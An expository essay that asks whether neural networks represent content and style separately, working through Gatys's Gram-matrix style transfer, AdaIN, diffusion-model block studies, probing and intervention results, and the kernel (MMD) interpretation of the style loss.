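# Style transfer in neural networks: what it shows about separate content and style representations and about compositional meaning

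## What style transfer is, and what it would mean for style and content to be separate

Style transfer is the machine learning task of producing a new version of an image or text that has the same content (what it depicts or says) in a different style (how it depicts or says it). The target style can come from a second input, such as a painting, or from a description, such as "more formal".

In *A Neural Algorithm of Artistic Style*, Gatys, Ecker and Bethge (2015) give a well-known example of style transfer for images. They redrew a photograph of the Neckarfront, the riverside of the German town of Tübingen, in the style of van Gogh's *The Starry Night*. The buildings stay where they are in the photograph, and the colours and small-scale texture come from the painting.

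*A Review of Text Style Transfer using Deep Learning* (Toshevska and Gievska, 2021) gives the example of turning the informal sentence "Gotta see both sides of the story" into the formal "You have to consider both sides of the story." Other examples in the review turn a curt request into a polite one, or Shakespeare's English into modern English. *From Theories on Styles to their Transfer in Text* (Troiano, Velutharambath and Klinger, 2021) defines the task as learning p(t′ | s, t), the probability of an output text t′ given a source text t and a desired stylistic attribute s. A good output has the new style, keeps the content and reads as if a person had written it. The paper also explains the reasoning behind the task, which is that if style and content are separate, one can change while the other stays the same. Most of the disagreement is about whether they are separate.

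### Writing an observation as x = f(c, s)

Let x be an observation, such as a picture or a sentence, with content c and style s, and let f be whatever process produces x from them, so that x = f(c, s). Given x₁ = f(c₁, s₁) and x₂ = f(c₂, s₂), style transfer means producing f(c₁, s₂).

The notation follows *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style* (von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues, 2021), which defines content as the part that stays fixed across a chosen set of changes and style as the part that may vary. What counts as content or style therefore depends on which changes are allowed. For example, if images may be flipped horizontally, left-right orientation counts as style.

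This setup does not require c and s to be statistically independent. Von Kügelgen and colleagues let content influence style, as it does when people write death notices in a solemn tone. They do assume that f is invertible, so that each x comes from exactly one pair (c, s). This is a strong assumption for language, because the same words can have different meanings. "What a lovely day" can be sincere praise of the weather or a sarcastic complaint about it.

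The function f describes how observations come about, not how a network works internally. A system might output f(c₁, s₂) every time without containing anything that corresponds to c or to s.

### A test sentence

Short informal remarks are forgiving, because almost any sensible paraphrase keeps their content. This one is less so:

> The nurse did not say that every patient had left.

"The nurse didn't say all the patients had cleared out" is a casual rewrite that keeps the meaning. "The nurse said not every patient had left" is just as fluent, but it moves the negation. In rough logical shorthand, the source is NOT SAY(nurse, EVERY patient left), and the second rewrite is SAY(nurse, NOT EVERY patient left). If the nurse said nothing, the source is true and the second rewrite is false.

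The faulty rewrite looks closer to the source than the good casual version does, because seven of its eight words occur in the source, while the casual version shares only "the", "nurse", "say" and "had". *Contextualizing Variation in Text Style Transfer Datasets* (2021) distinguishes keeping the details a sentence mentions from keeping its meaning, which a change of style can alter even when the details stay the same. Here c has to cover the meaning, including who did what, what the negation applies to and how sure the speaker is, and not just list the things mentioned.

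### How a network turns an input into internal states

A neural network computes in stages called layers. Each layer takes in numbers, combines them using weights learned in training, and passes new numbers on. The numbers between input and output are the network's internal states, and claims about "representation" are claims about these states.

In convolutional networks for images, a layer is a set of learned filters. Each filter responds more or less strongly at each position in the image, and the grid of its responses is called a feature map. The next layer applies its own filters to those maps, so later filters can respond to larger and more complicated patterns.

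Language models today are mostly transformers. A transformer splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each a vector, that is, a list of numbers. Every layer then updates the vectors. The vector for one token at one layer is a hidden state. Leaving aside a rescaling step, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe the update as a running sum:

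new state = old state + output of attention + output of a small feed-forward network

Attention brings in information from other positions in the text, and the feed-forward network then processes each position separately. By the middle layers, the hidden state at "left" in the nurse sentence may therefore also contain some information about "not" and "every". It need not resemble a dictionary entry for "left". The model computes probabilities for the next token from the last layer's states, and it generates the rewrite one token at a time.

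### Four claims that often run together

"The network separates style from content" can mean any of the following.

1. **Output control.** A user can make the system's outputs vary in one factor while the other stays fixed.
2. **Readability.** A researcher can read each factor from the network's internal states.
3. **Independent change.** A researcher can change each factor inside the network without disturbing the other.
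4. **Composition.** The content itself consists of parts that fill roles, such as who spoke and who left.

Style and content representations are usually called separable only if each can be read from the network and changed without changing the other. Being able to control the style and content of the output is a weaker condition, and a claim about compositional meaning is of a different kind.

**Output control** is a claim about a network's behaviour, so it can be tested without examining the network's internals. Researchers can vary the requested style over a fixed set of contents, then vary the contents in a fixed style, and judge both style and content in every output. The test is only as good as its judge of content, which is why sentences like the nurse's matter.

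For the same reason, we can learn little about a system's internal representations from how well it controls its outputs. A system could store a huge table of finished rewrites and have a row number, say 4,017, as its only internal state. It could control its outputs perfectly, yet no part of the row number would stand for "casual" or for what the nurse did. Sevetlidis (2026), in *A Fiber Criterion for Representation Identifiability in Supervised Learning*, proves a general version of this point for networks that learn from labelled examples. Such a network can be split into a representation and a head, the final stage that turns the representation into an output. Input-output behaviour fixes a property of the representation only if every admissible pair of representation and head with that behaviour shares the property. Many properties fail this condition, because we can append an extra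 quantity to the representation and have the head ignore it. If that quantity records how formal the sentence is, style becomes readable from the representation without any change in the outputs.

Researchers test **readability** with a probe, a small classifier they train to recover information from a network's internal states. A linear probe computes ŷ = g(Wh + b), where h is the state, W and b are learned numbers, and g converts the result into a prediction, such as "formal" or "casual". High accuracy means little without controls. If most of the formal sentences in the data concern hospitals, the probe may be detecting the topic rather than the style. A powerful enough probe can also learn the task itself (given the row numbers above, it could memorise the table), so Barez and colleagues recommend using simple probes and comparing them with probes trained on random labels.

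*Representation in large language models* (2025) points out that a failed probe shows less than a successful one. This is because a factor is decodable only relative to a family of probes, and a nonlinear probe may recover a factor that every linear probe misses. *Encoding, Decodability, and Use* (2026) distinguishes decodability from encoding and use. A factor is encoded if the network's state shares any information with it, and the network uses the factor if intervening to change its value alters the distribution of outputs. A factor can therefore be decodable but unused, as Sevetlidis's appended quantity is.

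Testing for **independent change** therefore requires intervening on the system. The bluntest intervention is ablation, which means removing or disabling part of the system to see what depends on it. Researchers also add a steering vector, a direction in the space of hidden states that they expect to shift the output in a certain way, such as making it more formal. They can also replace part of one input's hidden state with part of another's.

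A toy case shows why readability does not deliver this. Suppose a hidden state holds just two numbers, (c, c + s), with c = 1 for "the patients left" and 0 for "the patients stayed", and s = 1 for casual and 0 for formal. Both factors are perfectly readable: content is the first number, style is the second minus the first. Now try to delete style in a standard way, by removing from the state h its component along the direction w that the style probe uses:

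h′ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w

Here w = (−1, 1), and the formula turns the casual "left" state, (1, 2), into (1.5, 1.5). Style now reads 0, as intended, but content reads 1.5, a value with no meaning. In this toy example, subtracting 1 from the second number would set style to 0 without changing content. But the direction of that edit differs from the one that reads style, and a real network may have no direction that allows a clean edit. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) describes what that would look like in an image generator, where the neurons that change a person's hair colour also change the foliage behind them, and there may be no way to change one without the other.

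If the two are separate, changing style inside the network should alter the style of the output but not its meaning, and changing content should do the reverse. Barez and colleagues define a measure of this kind, called specificity, as the size of an intervention's effect on its target divided by the sum of its effects on the target and on a set of control behaviours. They also warn that when ablating a component changes nothing, the result is hard to interpret, because the network may hold the same information elsewhere.

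Positive results can also be ambiguous. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes showing that a component matters from showing what it does. Suppose ablating a component makes a model's prose casual. The component may have represented formality, or it may have kept the grammar correct, and sloppy grammar looks casual. To tell which, we need a case where the two explanations predict different results, such as the ablation's effect on text that was already casual.

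**Composition** concerns the internal structure of c. A compositional representation is built from reusable parts, and its meaning depends on the parts and how they combine. *Fully Distributed, Flexible Compositional Visual Representations via Soft Tensor Products* (2024) formalizes this as ψ(x) = C(ψ₁(a₁), …, ψₙ(aₙ)), where a separate function ψᵢ embeds each part aᵢ and a function C combines the results. C can be as simple as concatenating the vectors.

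That last detail is a problem for arguments from style transfer to compositional meaning, because a content vector followed by a style vector already satisfies the formula, with n = 2. An album of a thousand photographs and a set of twenty colour filters work the same way. Any filter can be applied to any photograph, which gives 20,000 pictures, and each factor can change without affecting the other, but the album doesn't describe what any photograph shows. A language model could in principle be like this, with one unanalysed code for "the nurse did not say that every patient had left" and an unrelated code for "the patient did not say that every nurse had left".

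Reuse across roles would count as evidence of more. The network should represent "nurse" in a common way in both of those sentences, along with something that marks who speaks and who leaves. An intervention that swaps the roles in the representation should then swap them in the output, even for combinations absent from the training data. The demand for this kind of structure is old in the debate over neural networks, and *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (2025) restates it as a call for representations with combinatorial structure and operations sensitive to that structure.

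The standard definition of compositionality says that structure and the meanings of the parts determine the meaning of the whole. In *A Complexity-Based Theory of Compositionality*, Elmoznino, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2024) object that "determine" allows any function, including an arbitrary table of idioms. They instead treat compositionality as a matter of degree, measured by C(Z) = K(Z) / K(Z | W). Z is the set of representations, and W is the set of symbol strings that best compresses them. K(Z) is the length of the shortest program that produces Z, and K(Z | W) is the length of the shortest program that produces Z when given W. The score is high when the representations are complex but a simple rule can rebuild them from recombinable symbols. Arbitrary codes for whole sentences would score low, because the rule would have to list every code.

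The four claims are not strictly ordered from weakest to strongest, because a network might build its content from parts in roles and still have style mixed into every part.

### The main views

Gatys and colleagues claim that a network trained only to recognise objects represents the content and style of images separably. The opposing view is that the separation comes from the method, because its designers calculate style from the network's responses, using a measure they defined to leave out layout.

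The case for separating style and content is harder to make for text, because the two are deeply entangled in natural language, as *EDITORS Know Your Style! Editing LoRA Subspaces for Stylistic Attribution and Imitation* (2026) puts it. Some researchers still think that a language model recombines a meaning with a style when it rewrites text, and they can point to general models that now do the task from a prompt alone, as *One Agent to Serve All* (2025) describes. Others, including the researchers behind a few studies in Troiano and colleagues' survey, think a system can rewrite text well without separating the two at all.

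## The case that image networks represent content and style separately

Researchers had a mathematical model of separate style and content well before neural networks could redraw photographs as paintings. Tenenbaum and Freeman (2000), in *Separating Style and Content with Bilinear Models*, used the two words for any pair of independent factors behind a set of observations, such as letter and font, word and accent, or a person's face and the direction it points in. Their model gives each style a vector a and each content a vector b. It then computes every number in the observation, for instance the brightness of pixel k, by multiplying the two:

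y_k = Σᵢⱼ wᵢⱼₖ aᵢ bⱼ

The weights w are the same for all styles and contents. Multiplication lets the effect of a style depend on the content, as it often does. For example, turning a head to the side moves the tip of a long nose further across the picture than the tip of a short one, but a model that only added a "turned" pattern to each face would change both faces in the same way. The model is bilinear, meaning that the observation is a linear function of either vector when the other stays fixed, and this is what Tenenbaum and Freeman mean by separability.

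In a more flexible version, y = Ab, each style has a matrix A instead of a vector. They fitted this version to recordings of 11 vowels by eight speakers of British English, labeled by vowel and speaker, and tested it on seven new speakers. The vowel vectors stayed fixed, while the program alternated between guessing the vowel in each recording and re-estimating the new speaker's matrix. It identified 75.8% of the vowels with speaker labels and 69.8% without them. The best method they knew of that didn't adjust for the speaker reached 61.7%, and random guessing would get about 9%. With photographs of faces, the same approach identified a new person's head pose 73.9% of the time, against 53.9% for copying the label of the most similar training picture.

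The model's results on new speakers and new faces are the real evidence, because with long enough vectors it can reproduce any training examples exactly. But the model does not discover which factor is style, because the training labels specify it. The researchers fitted the same face pictures once with pose as the style and once with identity as the style, and both versions worked. The two separate vectors are also part of the model's design. So the bilinear model shows that two separate codes can be enough to handle new combinations, but it does not show whether a network would develop such codes if they were not built in.

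### The Gatys algorithm, step by step

Gatys and colleagues started from VGG-19, an existing convolutional network trained to recognise objects in photographs. They used its 16 convolutional layers and 5 pooling layers, which shrink the feature maps by summarising neighbouring positions, and left out the final layers that classify the object. A label such as conv4_2 means the second convolutional layer in the fourth group.

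Each layer's response to an image is a matrix F, with a row for every filter and a column for every position, so F_ij is the response of filter i at position j. The algorithm keeps the network's weights fixed and changes the pixels of a new image until the network's responses to it match its responses to the photograph in one respect and to the painting in another.

**Content** is the response at conv4_2 itself. If P is the response to the photograph and F the response to the new image, the content loss is

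L_content = ½ Σᵢⱼ (F_ij − P_ij)²

Gatys, Ecker and Bethge chose the content layer after rebuilding a photograph from the responses of one layer at a time. The lower layers reproduced the pixels almost exactly. The higher layers preserved the objects and their arrangement but lost the fine detail, so they call the higher responses the content representation. Their 2016 paper, *Image Style Transfer Using Convolutional Neural Networks*, compared two content layers directly. With conv2_2, the painting's texture appeared to be laid over the photograph. With conv4_2, edges and colours changed to suit the painting while the scene stayed recognisable.

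**Style** is a Gram matrix, a table of how strongly each pair of feature maps is active together, summed over all positions k:

G_ij = Σ_k F_ik F_jk

Here is the calculation for a layer with two feature maps and four positions:

F₁ = [1, 0, 2, 0]
F₂ = [0, 1, 0, 2]

G₁₁ = 1·1 + 0·0 + 2·2 + 0·0 = 5
G₂₂ = 0·0 + 1·1 + 0·0 + 2·2 = 5
G₁₂ = G₂₁ = 1·0 + 0·1 + 2·0 + 0·2 = 0

The Gram matrix is therefore [[5, 0], [0, 5]]. Suppose the first filter responds to blue and the second to swirls. The two fives mean the image contains both, and the zeros mean they never occur in the same place. If the swirls moved to where the blue is, so that F₂ became [1, 0, 2, 0], the matrix would be [[5, 5], [5, 5]].

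Rearranging the original picture, with both maps' responses moving together, gives F₁ = [2, 1, 0, 0] and F₂ = [0, 0, 1, 2]. The Gram matrix is still [[5, 0], [0, 5]], because a sum over positions does not depend on their order. The style loss between the two arrangements is therefore 0, while the content loss is 4.

For each layer, the style loss compares the new image's Gram matrix G with the painting's, A:

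E = 1/(4N²M²) Σᵢⱼ (G_ij − A_ij)²

where N is the number of feature maps and M the number of positions. For the two-map example, moving the swirls onto the blue costs 50/256, or about 0.2. The full style loss is the average of E over five layers, conv1_1, conv2_1, conv3_1, conv4_1 and conv5_1. Together the five layers cover everything from single brush marks to larger shapes.

The last step combines the two losses:

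L_total = α L_content + β L_style

The new image begins as random noise. The algorithm uses backpropagation to calculate how each pixel affects the loss, changes the pixels slightly to reduce it, and repeats. Gatys and colleagues found that starting from the photograph or the painting instead made little difference, apart from biasing the result slightly towards the layout of the starting image. Generating an image of about 512 by 512 pixels could take up to an hour on the graphics processors of the time.

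### What they meant by "separable"

Gatys and colleagues said their key finding was that the network's representations of content and style are "separable", by which they meant that both can be manipulated independently to make new, meaningful images. Their evidence was a set of pictures showing the same Tübingen photograph in the styles of van Gogh, Turner, Munch, Picasso and Kandinsky. The 2016 version adds a view of London by day with the colours and lighting of New York at night, so the method does not depend on paintings.

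This is good evidence that the algorithm can control content and style separately in the output image. It is also evidence that one network's responses contain enough information to recover both, if a Gram matrix is a fair measure of style. It is weaker evidence that the two can be changed independently inside the network, because the algorithm never edits an internal state. It searches for pixels that produce the desired responses, and the search could succeed even if every feature map responded to both content and style.

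They suggested that a network might come to separate the two because object recognition favours invariance to appearance. A dog is still a dog in fog or under a yellow street lamp, so a network that recognises dogs has to cope with all the variation that doesn't change the dog's identity. Representations that separate what is in an image from how it looks would be very practical for this. They also suggested that the human ability to enjoy art might have the same origin.

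The argument has a gap, because a network could also become invariant to appearance by discarding information about it. The style results are evidence against a complete loss. The most attractive images came from matching Gram matrices in layers up to conv5_1, so the late layers still carry usable information about appearance. The explanation also implies that training on objects matters, so style transfer with random, untrained weights is an important test of it.

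They wrote that content and style "cannot be completely disentangled" because there is usually no image that satisfies both losses perfectly. This is because VGG-19 computes conv5_1 from conv4_2, so an image with exactly the photograph's responses at conv4_2 must also have its responses at conv5_1, and therefore the same Gram matrix there. Such an image can't match the painting's style perfectly unless the painting happens to have that Gram matrix too.

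The weights α and β set the compromise. The 2015 pictures used a ratio α/β of 10⁻³ or 10⁻⁴. Gatys and colleagues later varied it over a wider range for a single pair of images:

- At 10⁻⁴, the result was a textured version of the painting, with hardly anything left of the photograph.
- At 10⁻¹, the photograph was clear but had taken on little of the painting's style.

The ratios are small partly because the two losses are on different scales, so a ratio of 10⁻³ does not mean that style counts a thousand times as much as content. But giving one factor more relative weight still makes the image match the other less closely.

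By 2016 they had also become more careful about the claim. They called the representations "well separable", but added that they allow the separation only "at least to some extent", and that separating content from style is "not necessarily a well defined problem". A painter's style might include brush strokes, colours, composition and even the choice of subject. They gave the example that no image can be in the style of *The Starry Night* without containing shapes that resemble the stars. They counted a transfer as successful if the result looked like the painting and showed the objects in the photograph, and acknowledged that this criterion was neither precise nor universally accepted.

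### Style as a mean and a variance

The next advances made the method faster, and in the process they reduced style to far fewer numbers. Huang and Belongie (2017), in *Arbitrary Style Transfer in Real-time with Adaptive Instance Normalization*, replaced the search over pixels with a single pass through a network, which made the transfer nearly a thousand times faster. Their central operation, adaptive instance normalization or AdaIN, takes one feature map x from the photograph and the same filter's map y from the painting. In slightly simpler notation than that of *Artistic Neural Style Transfer Algorithms with Activation Smoothing* (2024), the formula is

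AdaIN(x, y) = σ(y) · (x − μ(x)) / σ(x) + μ(y)

where μ is the mean of a map over all positions and σ is its standard deviation, the square root of the variance. Take a photograph's map [1, 3, 1, 3], with mean 2 and standard deviation 1, and a painting's map with mean 10 and standard deviation 4. The result is [6, 14, 6, 14]. The high and low points stay where the photograph put them, and their overall level and contrast now come from the painting. The first few layers of VGG-19 supply the maps, and a second network, the decoder, learns to turn the altered maps back into a picture.

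Each diagonal entry of the Gram matrix equals M(μ² + σ²), so it depends only on the mean and variance of one map. For [1, 0, 2, 0] the mean is 0.75 and the variance is 0.6875, which gives 4 × (0.5625 + 0.6875) = 5, as before. AdaIN therefore sets the diagonal entries but not the others, which recorded whether the blue and the swirls coincided. In a layer with 512 feature maps, a Gram matrix has 131,328 distinct entries, while AdaIN transfers 1,024 numbers.

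AdaIN also comes closer than the original algorithm to changing style independently of content. It edits the network's internal states by replacing the mean and variance of each feature map while leaving the spatial pattern alone, and the picture changes style but keeps its layout. However, this result is partly due to the decoder, which is trained on feature maps edited in this way.

Ghiasi, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the structure of a real-time, arbitrary neural artistic stylization network*, trained a network to predict a painting's style numbers instead of calculating them by formula. Earlier work had trained one network to handle 32 paintings by giving each its own set of means and standard deviations. Ghiasi's group added a second network that predicts this set, 2,758 numbers in all, for any painting, after first compressing the painting to 100 numbers. They trained both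 networks together on 79,433 paintings and a large collection of photographs.

Most importantly, the network transferred the styles of new paintings about as well as those of paintings it had trained on. The average style loss was about 20,800 over 1,024 training paintings and about 19,500 over 1,024 new ones, and the content losses were almost identical. The network needed roughly 16,000 training paintings to do this, and even the full model had higher style losses on paintings whose Gram matrices were far from any in the training set.

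A comparison with other methods gives a rough estimate of how much the compression worsens the style match. The average style loss on new paintings was 11,200 for Gatys-style direct optimization, 19,500 for the learned style space and 25,600 for AdaIN. AdaIN also had the highest content loss. These scores all use the Gram-matrix definition of style, so they measure how well each method imitates the original algorithm and can't be used to judge whether the definition is right.

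Ghiasi and colleagues then plotted the 100-number codes for 3,768 paintings by 20 artists on a two-dimensional map. Paintings with similar colours and spatial structures clustered together, and one region held a large share of Monet's Impressionist works, although the network had received no artist labels. The researchers could also blend codes smoothly. Using a photograph as its own "painting" left it essentially unchanged, so they could increase a style gradually from nothing by blending the photograph's code with a painting's.

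A code that works on any photograph, extends to new paintings and blends smoothly closely resembles the style vector of the bilinear model, and it was learned without style labels. But the architecture still has separate routes for the photograph and the painting. The clusters are also ambiguous. Monet often painted water and gardens, so the clustering may come partly from what the paintings depict. If so, the style code also contains some content, and the map alone cannot rule this out.

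### Content and style in image generators

Image generation has since moved to diffusion models, which start from noise and remove it step by step, guided by a text prompt. In one way they are a better test of whether content and style separate spontaneously, because their usual training doesn't label which words or features count as style. But a prompt such as "a cow by Rembrandt" already has separate words for content and style.

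*Implicit Style-Content Separation using B-LoRA* (2024) looked for content and style in different parts of SDXL, an openly available diffusion model. SDXL's network is a series of blocks that each receive the prompt, so the researchers could give one block a different prompt from the rest and see how the image changed. They did this for six blocks, using 400 pairs of prompts. They found that one block particularly affected content and another particularly affected colour, which the test used as a stand-in for style. This measure leaves out brushwork and most of what distinguishes one painter from another.

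They put the finding to use with LoRA, a cheap way of adjusting a trained network. Instead of changing a large weight matrix W freely, LoRA adds a product of two thin matrices:

W′ = W + BA

A LoRA of rank 4 for a 1,000 by 1,000 weight matrix trains 8,000 numbers instead of a million. B-LoRA trains LoRAs for only the two chosen blocks, using a single picture. A user can then keep the content LoRA, the style LoRA or both, and combine LoRAs from different pictures.

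Later work has kept B-LoRA's general idea but found its division too simple. *UnZipLoRA* (2024) describes the split as coarse-grained because it fails to recover what the subject of a stylised picture would look like without the style. Recovering the subject is a demanding and rather good test of separation, since a content code with no style in it ought to make it possible. The supplement to *UnZipLoRA* (2025) explains that one block is enough for simple pictures but cannot hold all the content of a finely detailed one. The method therefore uses an additional block for content and a whole group of blocks for style.

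B-LoRA learns the content and style additions at the same time. *ConsisLoRA* (2025) first learns the content of the style picture, then freezes that addition and learns the style separately, so that the style addition is less likely to absorb the content. The need for this precaution suggests that the blocks do not keep content and style separate on their own.

The clearest measurements come from *SplitFlux* (2025), which repeats the prompt-swapping test on Flux, a newer image generator with 57 blocks. The first 19 blocks process the text and the image separately, and the other 38 process them together. The researchers gave a second prompt to a chosen range of blocks and counted how often that prompt's content or style appeared in the image. They used an object detector to identify the content and a vision-language model to assess the style.

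| Blocks that received the second prompt | Its content appeared | Its style appeared |
|---|---|---|
| 1–19 | 0% | 0% |
| 20–57 | 100% | 100% |
| 20–29 | 100% | 0% |
| 30–57 | 0% | 95% |

Neuroscientists call a pattern like the one in the last two rows a double dissociation, in which interfering with one part affects only one function and interfering with another part affects only the other. It is much stronger evidence than a set of attractive pictures because the researchers intervened inside the model and checked both factors each time.

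Still, the test shows where the prompt has its effect, which may not be where the model holds the information. When blocks 30 to 57 receive the second prompt, the picture continues to show the first prompt's object, so information about that object must have passed through those blocks. Flux seems to determine content before style, but its later states could mix the two thoroughly.

*The Cow of Rembrandt* (2025) suggests that the division also varies with the prompt and the artistic style. It uses cross-attention, the part of a generator that links words in the prompt to places in the image, to map the pixels each word influences. In many cases, content words mainly influenced the regions containing objects, and style words influenced backgrounds and textures. Even these cases are a little odd as evidence, since Rembrandt's style should affect the cow as much as the field behind it. Separating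 objects from backgrounds only partly separates content from style.

### Reading both factors from vision models

Researchers can examine internal representations more directly in networks that analyse images. A vision-language model, which answers questions about pictures, has a vision encoder that turns the image into vectors and a language model that processes those vectors along with the text. *Interpreting style–content parsing in vision–language models* (2025) traced style and content through the layers of a large vision-language model. The vision encoder strongly preserved style while becoming steadily more selective for content. The language layers then strengthened content further and weakened style. Prompts could shift this balance modestly, but content remained dominant in the deeper layers.

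*Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) shows a similar shift with simpler images. The researchers took 36 images of single objects, averaged the model's vectors over each object, and computed how similar every pair of images was at each layer. They then checked how well shared shape or shared colour explained the similarities. Switching the prompt between shape and colour changed how strongly each attribute organised the vectors, though shape dominated under both prompts. The representation of a picture in these models therefore depends on the prompt. Both results show how prominent each factor is, but not whether either can change without the other.

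Researchers disagree about how much style survives in models trained on images alone. According to *StyleDecoupler* (2026), these models suppress style, while models trained on images and text together encode both style and content. Its method relies on this difference by treating the image-only model's vector as a representation of content, then extracting from the other model's vector a part that shares as little information with it as possible. If the paper is right about image-only models, the explanation by Gatys and colleagues needs amending, because networks would reach invariance largely by suppressing style.

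But a probe can recover style from a network's vectors even when style contributes little to the overall distance between pictures. *Probing vision transformers across abstraction and style*, a poster from the University of Toronto, reports that in the late layers of a vision transformer, a picture's nearest neighbours are rarely in the same artistic style. A linear probe still recovers the style from the same vector, and a second linear probe recovers the object.

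Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, provide the most thorough version of this evidence. They look for a matrix Q that turns a network's state h into three blocks of numbers:

Qh = [content, style, remainder]

They compare three kinds of Q. The first can only reorder the neurons, so it separates content from style only if some neurons encode content and others encode style. The second can rotate the whole space of states. The third can be any invertible linear map, within a limit on how much it stretches some directions relative to others. Only the third kind can separate content from style in the toy state (c, c + s) from the previous section.

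To train Q, they rendered each of 800 photographs in the styles of 800 paintings, which gave 640,000 images. They adjusted Q so that two versions of the same photograph would have similar content blocks, and two photographs in the same style would have similar style blocks. They then tested it on 100 new photographs, each rendered in 100 new styles. Each test image shared its content with 99 others and its style with another 99, and the researchers checked which of these were among its 99 nearest neighbours in each block.

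For Swin-Base, a vision transformer, the table gives the ratio of the match rate in the right block to the match rate in the wrong one. A style ratio of 16, for example, means neighbours in the style block shared the image's style 16 times as often as neighbours in the content block. A ratio of 1 means no separation.

| Permitted map | Style ratio | Content ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Reordering neurons | 1.1 | 1.0 |
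| Rotation | 7.2 | 2.6 |
| Invertible linear map | 16.1 | 5.3 |

The states therefore have directions that specialise in content or style, although individual neurons hardly specialise at all. The invertible maps also gave the best separation in several other families of networks, including the VGG family that Gatys and colleagues used. The main exception was the ResNet family, another widely used design, which had weak style retrieval under every kind of map.

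Saha and colleagues tested whether a flexible enough map could create a separation that the network itself lacks. When they shuffled the content and style labels before training, the ratios fell to about 1. They also tried to separate the identity of a handwritten digit's exact image from the digit it shows. The method failed, as it should, because the image determines the digit. These controls make it hard to attribute the original result to the fitting procedure.

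The separation is lopsided, however, because the style block also holds a good deal of information about content, at least for very close matches. The style block's single nearest neighbour had the right content 69% as often as the content block's did. In the other direction, the content block's nearest neighbour had the right style only 14% as often as the style block's did.

The choice of images is a bigger limitation. A style-transfer program made all the stylised pictures, so "style" in this experiment means whatever that program changes. A network could have a separate direction for those changes and still mix content with aspects of style that such programs do not alter, such as composition. When people viewed ordinary photographs in a brain scanner, the style block better predicted activity in early visual areas, which process texture and other local features, and the content block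 better predicted activity in the higher areas associated with recognising objects. The two blocks therefore capture a real difference in ordinary photographs too, though it may be closer to a difference between simple and complex features than to one between style and content.

The vision experiments also measured only what each block retrieves. Saha and colleagues say the next step is to remove the content block and see whether object recognition suffers while judgements of texture survive. Their work on small recurrent networks, which process input over time, shows why that test matters. In networks trained to judge either the motion or the colour of a stimulus, they found single directions that tracked the two inputs well (R² of 0.77 and 0.76), but removing any one of them changed accuracy by less than half a percent.

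## The case that the image method itself creates the separation

Gatys and colleagues use two different calculations to get content and style from the same feature maps. The network produces the feature maps, but the researchers chose the calculations, which may account for most of the separation. If so, the method should also work with an untrained network.

### What the Gram matrix leaves out

Rearranging the four positions in the worked example left the Gram matrix unchanged, and the same holds for feature maps of any size. In matrix form, the Gram matrix is FFᵀ. Reordering the positions multiplies F by a permutation matrix Π, a table of zeros and ones that shuffles the columns. Since ΠΠᵀ is the identity matrix,

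(FΠ)(FΠ)ᵀ = FΠΠᵀFᵀ = FFᵀ

The style loss ignores position whether the numbers in F come from a trained network, an untrained one or a random number generator. So the fact that it ignores where the stars are in *The Starry Night* is no evidence that VGG-19 has learned to separate style from layout.

Filter responses from a real image can't be reordered as freely as a list of numbers. Neighbouring positions cover overlapping patches of pixels, so most reorderings don't correspond to any possible image, and arrangements that fit inside one patch tend to be preserved. Some layout is also preserved by accident. *Texture Synthesis Using Convolutional Neural Networks* (Gatys, Ecker and Bethge, 2015), which introduced the Gram matrix method, reports that a yellow box in the corner of a source picture kept reappearing near the same corner of the generated ones. It also reports that some feature maps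 respond only along the edges of the image, possibly because the network pads its borders with zeros.

The same study gives a stronger reason to doubt that the Gram matrix isolates style. The researchers trained a linear classifier to identify the object in a photograph using only the Gram matrix of the last pooling layer. The correct label was among its top five predictions 87.7% of the time, compared with 88.6% for the full network. If content is what an image depicts, this "style" measure contains most of the information about which objects are present and mainly leaves out how they are arranged.

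### Style as a distribution of local features

Li, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Demystifying Neural Style Transfer*, asked why matching Gram matrices transfers style at all. They treated every position in the image as one sample. Let f_k be the list of all filter responses at position k of the new image, which is column k of F, and let s_k be the same for the painting. Assume both images have M positions. The style loss compares the Gram matrices G and A, and its first term is

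Σᵢⱼ G_ij² = Σᵢⱼ (Σ_k F_ik F_jk)(Σ_l F_il F_jl)
= Σ_kl (Σᵢ F_ik F_il)(Σⱼ F_jk F_jl)
= Σ_kl (f_k · f_l)²

The second line only changes the order of the sums. The other terms work the same way, so for a layer with N feature maps

E = 1/(4N²M²) Σ_kl [(f_k · f_l)² + (s_k · s_l)² − 2(f_k · s_l)²]

Apart from a constant, this is a standard statistical measure of the distance between two distributions, the squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). To compute it, we apply a function φ to every sample, average the results within each set, and measure the distance between the averages:

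MMD² = ‖(1/M) Σ_k φ(f_k) − (1/M) Σ_k φ(s_k)‖²

Expanding the square leaves only products of the form φ(x)·φ(y). A formula that gives these products directly is called a kernel, and here the kernel is (x·y)². For two feature maps, φ(x) = (x₁², x₂², √2 x₁x₂) gives this kernel. The average of φ over all positions then consists of the entries of the Gram matrix, up to constant factors, so E = MMD²/(4N²).

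We can check this on the earlier example in which the swirls moved onto the blue. The original columns are (1, 0), (0, 1), (2, 0) and (0, 2), and the altered columns are (1, 1), (0, 0), (2, 2) and (0, 0). The three sums are 50, 100 and 50, so the total is 50 + 100 − 2·50 = 50. Dividing by 4N²M² = 256 gives 50/256, the same loss as before.

On this account, the algorithm gives the new image roughly the same mix of local features as the painting, wherever they occur. The derivation doesn't require the network to have a representation of style. The Gram matrix isn't essential either, since Li and colleagues also got good transfers by matching means and standard deviations, by using a Gaussian kernel, and by using a linear kernel, which compares only the average response of each filter. The choice affected how the result looked, and in the higher layers the linear kernel gave thicker strokes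 than the Gram matrix.

Two different distributions of responses can have the same Gram matrix. As *Style is a Distribution of Features* (2020) points out, reversing the sign of every response leaves the matrix unchanged, because (−x)(−y) = xy. The paper suggests this is a major reason the method works much worse with a version of VGG-19 that centres its responses on zero.

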